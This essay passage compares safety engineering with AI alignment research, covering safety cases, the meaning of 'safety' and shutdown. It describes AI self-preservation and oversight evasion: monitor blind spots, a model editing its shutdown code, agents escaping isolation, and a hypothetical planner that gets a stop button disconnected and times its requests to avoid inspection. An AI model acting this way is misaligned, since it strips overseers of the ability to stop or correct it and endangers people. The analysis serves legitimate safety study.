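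Current AI monitors are a long way from that. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. It caught 8 of them every time and never caught 20 of them. If the monitor had an independent one-in-two chance of catching an attack on each attempt, it would miss all ten times for only about one attack in a thousand. The 20 misses must therefore be systematic failures, and running the same monitor again wouldn't help. An agent that used one of those 20 methods would probably get through.

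Some alignment researchers agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that developers can't reliably align an opaque model today. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to work on superhuman AI. In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that nobody can build such a system safely with anything like present methods, however rigorous their engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should put guards around an opaque model, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue against building a superhuman one at all because they expect it to get past the guards.

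### What the word "safety" covers

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, accuses the AI community of confusing a system that meets its intent with a system that is safe. In engineering terms, alignment with human values is a system requirement, which describes what people need the system to do. Safety concerns the harm the system may cause, whether or not it does what they need.

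Khlaaf illustrates the difference with an automated car. A system requirement is that the car must get into the right lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reached the right lane by forcing others to brake hard would meet the first requirement and break the second.

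This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks a well-aligned planner needs no safety assessment. A planner that did exactly what the warehouse's owner intended could still send robots too fast past people the owner hadn't thought about. The criticism is less fair to research on shutdown. Soares and colleagues proposed corrigibility for cases where the designers have got the goal wrong, so it is closer to a protective measure than to a statement of intent. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* also treats error-tolerant designs and the specification of values as separate problems.

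A disconnected stop button is a hazard by Khlaaf's own definitions, whatever caused it. The planner fits less well into Khlaaf's division between safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, and security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. Here the threat comes from inside the system and targets people's protection against it. If a company has separate safety and security teams, each might assume the other is responsible for the planner.

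Several other words cause similar confusion:

| Word | Usual sense in machine safety | A common sense in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from intolerable risk in a particular use | Prevention of catastrophe from future AI |
| Failure | Something no longer performs its required function | Also covers a system that works as trained and pursues the wrong goal |
| Control | Keeping a process within set limits | People's ability to correct or stop an AI system |
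| Off-switch | A device that halts a machine | Sometimes the ability of governments to halt AI development |

Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works, used "off-switch" in the last of these senses in testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca. Bourgon described it as the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose strict limits on AI development. An engineer who took the word to mean a red button would misunderstand the proposal.

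Nothing failed, in the narrower sense of the word, when the planner filed its work order. But car engineers do assess this kind of harm, under the term "safety of the intended functionality", which covers dangers from a system that is working as designed. The two fields disagree more about whether a machine could cause such harm by planning than about whether it exists.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They reject a definition limited to future catastrophes because it pushes aside work on bias and privacy. They also reject defining AI safety as simply a branch of safety engineering, since that would exclude theoretical work, including Thornley's. Their definition includes both the engineer who measures the robot's stopping distance and the theorist who works out what the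 planner gains by tampering. They expect the definition to affect who gets funding and who advises governments, though it can't show whose methods work.

Safety engineers are having a similar argument among themselves. In *AI Safety*, Habli and McDermid (2024) ask whether their field can realistically expand to cover the moral, social and economic harms of AI.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the new meanings are themselves dangerous. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", or using established safety terms in changed senses, so that a buyer such as an army may think a system has met a standard when it hasn't. They also consider claims about AI autonomy speculative. That view is harder to defend for an agent that can reach its stop channel, because in Palisade's robot dog trials a language model changed the code that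 would have shut it down.

### Safety cases for AI

The dispute about borrowed words is sharpest over the term "safety case", which means a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

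Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that the AI versions depart from the method they borrow. Most are made once a model is finished, on the grounds that tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to decisions made throughout its design, not just to tests in which it didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published AI template that gives evidence for the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" but no argument linking the two.

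A safety case written late might rest on the planner having left the stop buttons alone during 1,000 simulated shifts. That proves little if the planner can recognise a simulation. A case developed from the start would have to cover why the planner can file maintenance requests at all, what behaviour its training rewarded, and who inspects a robot before a technician disconnects anything. The answers about maintenance requests and inspections hold even if the planner behaves well only in tests, so Feakins and colleagues are right about this example.

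The aerospace comparison weakens on the question about training. An engineer can explain why a thicker blade resists cracking, but nobody can yet explain in the same way why a particular training method would stop a planner from filing false work orders.

Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case for two dangers: a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. For each, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. As an example of reducing a risk, they cite training by OpenAI and the AI evaluation company Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might then accept the residual risk. But those percentages come from tests, and a deceptive model might be the most likely to behave differently when tested.

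Khlaaf and Myers West raise a more basic question: who decided how much risk is acceptable? They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. He thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. AI companies both measure the risk and choose the limit, and Khlaaf and Myers West complain that the resulting claims often contain no number. When a company promises that a model will not "autonomously" try to "undermine" safety measures, a warehouse operator still can't tell how many disconnected emergency stop buttons to expect.

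Even if the probability of human extinction were known, multiplying it by severity would not give a usable measure of risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity seems infinite, so even the smallest probability gives an infinite risk. They turn to a British legal principle that requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop reducing a risk when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle doesn't solve the problem, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Somebody would still have to put a finite value on human survival or decide that no chance of extinction is acceptable.

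### The organisation around the stop

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, thinks technical AI safety researchers focus on the wrong thing. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts that concentrates on general-purpose models and technical remedies. Dobbe argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its staff, its procedures and the people it affects, so an AI model can't be safe on its own.

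Dobbe therefore distinguishes safety from reliability. A highly accurate face-recognition system can help its owners persecute people, so reliability isn't enough to make a system safe. It isn't always necessary either. Airlines use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, but they still fly safely because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

In its summary of Dobbe's argument, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute applies it to Boeing and lists causes including a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest with the authorities, and Boeing's excessive influence over its own oversight. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the 737 crashes to a missing requirement about a faulty sensor. Dobbe's approach is to examine what kind of company lets such a requirement go missing.

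The technician in the warehouse illustrates Dobbe's point. If a second person had to inspect the robot before anyone disconnected its button, the false work order would fail, whatever the planner's goals. OpenAI's staff likewise had a working alert on 27 June and decided to let the evaluation run, so better monitoring wouldn't have helped unless someone acted on it.

An alignment researcher could reply that the planner can influence the organisation too, so a procedure that works against careless colleagues may not work against a planner that studies it. The planner could learn which technicians skip the inspection and send its requests during their shifts, or file thirty honest requests so that the false one looks routine.

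Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that in safety-critical settings it may be wiser to use something simpler. A dispatching program that can only choose routes can't write a false work order. Using one is the surest remedy for the warehouse, but it gives up whatever the planner did better. *Un-unpluggability*, an alignment essay, gives much the same advice about AI in general, arguing that the most reliable protection is not to build systems that people can't unplug.

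### A stop that comes too late

Alignment researchers accuse engineers of assuming that the stop will still work when someone wants to use it. Soares and colleagues worry that AI systems, which are easy to correct today, may become harder to correct once they can consider ways to avoid being shut down.

Stuart Russell expects AI systems to act in advance to protect themselves. Conitzer infers that if people plan to watch an AI system and shut it down once it looks too capable, they may see the danger too late to stop the system from preventing its own shutdown. A proof test can't give advance warning if the system gains the ability to interfere with shutdown between tests.

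Yudkowsky and Soares don't trust an off-switch. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that companies are reluctant to switch off systems that earn them money, and have explained away earlier warning signs. They also argue that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might already be running on stolen computers or in a hostile state's data centre.

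How far this applies to the planner depends on what it can access. It could wait to file the work order until a busy night when nobody would check, and it could copy its program to another server. But if the planner uses a language model that runs on the provider's computers, the copy would need the same provider, which could cut off both. To keep running after that, the planner would have to steal the model, which is much harder than fooling a technician. As Thorstad would point out, it isn't settled that training would produce an agent inclined to do any of this.

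The events of 2026 fit part of their account. OpenAI's agents attacked another company before the people in charge understood what was happening, but those people could still shut the models down afterwards. Those were research models, so the case is weak evidence about whether a company would give up revenue. Anthropic withdrew two commercial models in June, which shows that a company can turn off a product, but it did so only after a government order that it disputed.

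In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares support kill switches in AI chips and emergency shutdown procedures for large data centres, and note that engineers design nuclear reactors for rapid shutdown. They consider these measures cheap and think they could help in marginal cases, but don't think they would be enough, because a dangerous system might give no warning, or people might respond badly to one.

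### Learning from accidents

Yudkowsky and Soares admire the safety engineering of other industries and criticise AI companies for falling short of it. American aviation has about one fatal accident in 20 million flight hours. When an engine's fan blade broke, investigators found that a fatigue crack had caused the failure after 32,636 flight cycles, and they compared the blade with cracked ones from other engines. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts this with AI companies, which carry on after seeing odd behaviour in their models.

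NASA accepts at most a 1-in-270 chance that a launch will kill its crew. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%, which is 27 to 68 times as high. NASA's figure is a limit that a design has to meet, while Amodei's is a personal estimate about a whole technology. That difference supports the complaint, since Khlaaf and Myers West, who would agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on very little else, also find such a limit missing.

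The comparison with aviation also shows a deeper disagreement about whether engineers can rely on learning from failures. Investigators could study the broken blade, and airlines could then inspect the others. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity gets only "one real shot" at superhuman AI, because people may not be able to correct a system that has escaped their control. If they are right, engineers could not learn from accidents, which is how they have learned most in the past.

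People can sometimes rule out a disaster without running a test. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton decided not to proceed with the project if the chance was above 3 in 1,000,000, and the physicists could calculate that chance because they understood the laws involved. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a trained AI model.

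If the warehouse planner gets a stop button disconnected, someone may get hurt, but the owner can still investigate, take away the planner's access to the maintenance form, warn other warehouses and try again. The argument that people get only one attempt applies only to an agent whose success would leave people unable to respond.

### A bounded machine or a general agent

Much of the disagreement comes from the two fields having different systems in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range of systems, from a car in which AI handles perception and conventional engineering does much of the rest, to a general language model that can do almost any task a person does at a computer. An engineer can list the car's hazards, but would find it hard even to define a correct answer for the general model, let alone check for one.

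MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* drew a similar boundary in 2015. It called safety engineering indispensable and compared it to keeping a rocket from exploding, while it compared alignment to working out how to aim the rocket at the Moon. A civilisation without the mathematics for this might start by asking how fast to fire a cannonball so that it orbits an airless, perfectly round Earth. MIRI imagined a practical engineer replying that nobody is going to fire rockets out of cannons.

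This is a reasonable defence of simple models, but an analogy can't show that the theory of ideal agents will be as useful for AI as celestial mechanics was for spaceflight. The theory is of modest use in the warehouse. Someone who has worked through why an agent with a fixed goal might avoid being stopped will think to check the maintenance form, which a list of component failures would leave out.

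How much the general agent matters then depends on forecasts. In October 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby thought the existential threats were remote, because current technology was a long way from real intelligence, and they called attention to those threats a distraction. Their urgent concern was "fairly good" or "fairly general" AI, only a little more powerful than the systems of the time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face nine months later belong in that class, so the attack bears out their concern. It also makes their view that the existential threats were remote harder to defend, because the agents had already got past measures meant to isolate them.

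They expect the response to an existential threat to come from outside the system, for example from people joining forces to destroy it ("coordinated destructive resistance"). Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superhuman system would have planned for that. If AI never becomes more capable than the planner, guards, narrow permissions and a second signature may be enough. Someone who expects far more capable agents within a few years has reason to doubt any stop that depends on people noticing the danger first.

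### People who use both approaches

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute tries to apply system safety to the loss of human control over AI. The title comes from a textbook by Nancy Leveson, the MIT professor whose work Dobbe also relies on. Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Whoever supervises a process has to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act, and a weakness in any of these steps can lead to an accident.

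The essay adds that an AI agent can affect the people and institutions supervising it. The planner's false fault report distorts what the supervisor observes, and a persuasive explanation would distort how the supervisor interprets it. If the planner started copies elsewhere, the supervisor could no longer act on all of them. The same method applies to company boards, regulators and courts, which AI could influence through lobbying or propaganda. It gives an assessor a list of places to check, but no way to calculate how likely the planner is to attack any of them.

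A systems safety engineer who works on autonomous vehicles and campaigns about existential risk criticizes both communities. The engineer says many safety professionals assume their existing frameworks will carry over to advanced AI, or refuse to see a problem at all. In the engineer's view, many AI safety researchers rightly reject that assumption, but then throw out everything the profession knows about assurance.

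This engineer's experience with vehicles suggests that the two sides have much in common. The specification has to assume that the machine will follow every instruction in the narrowest and least helpful way. A planner told "do not disable the stop button" could still ask a technician to disable it. A more careful engineer would write the rule about the robot instead, so that its motors get no power after maintenance until a person has pressed the button and a separate controller has confirmed that the stop works.
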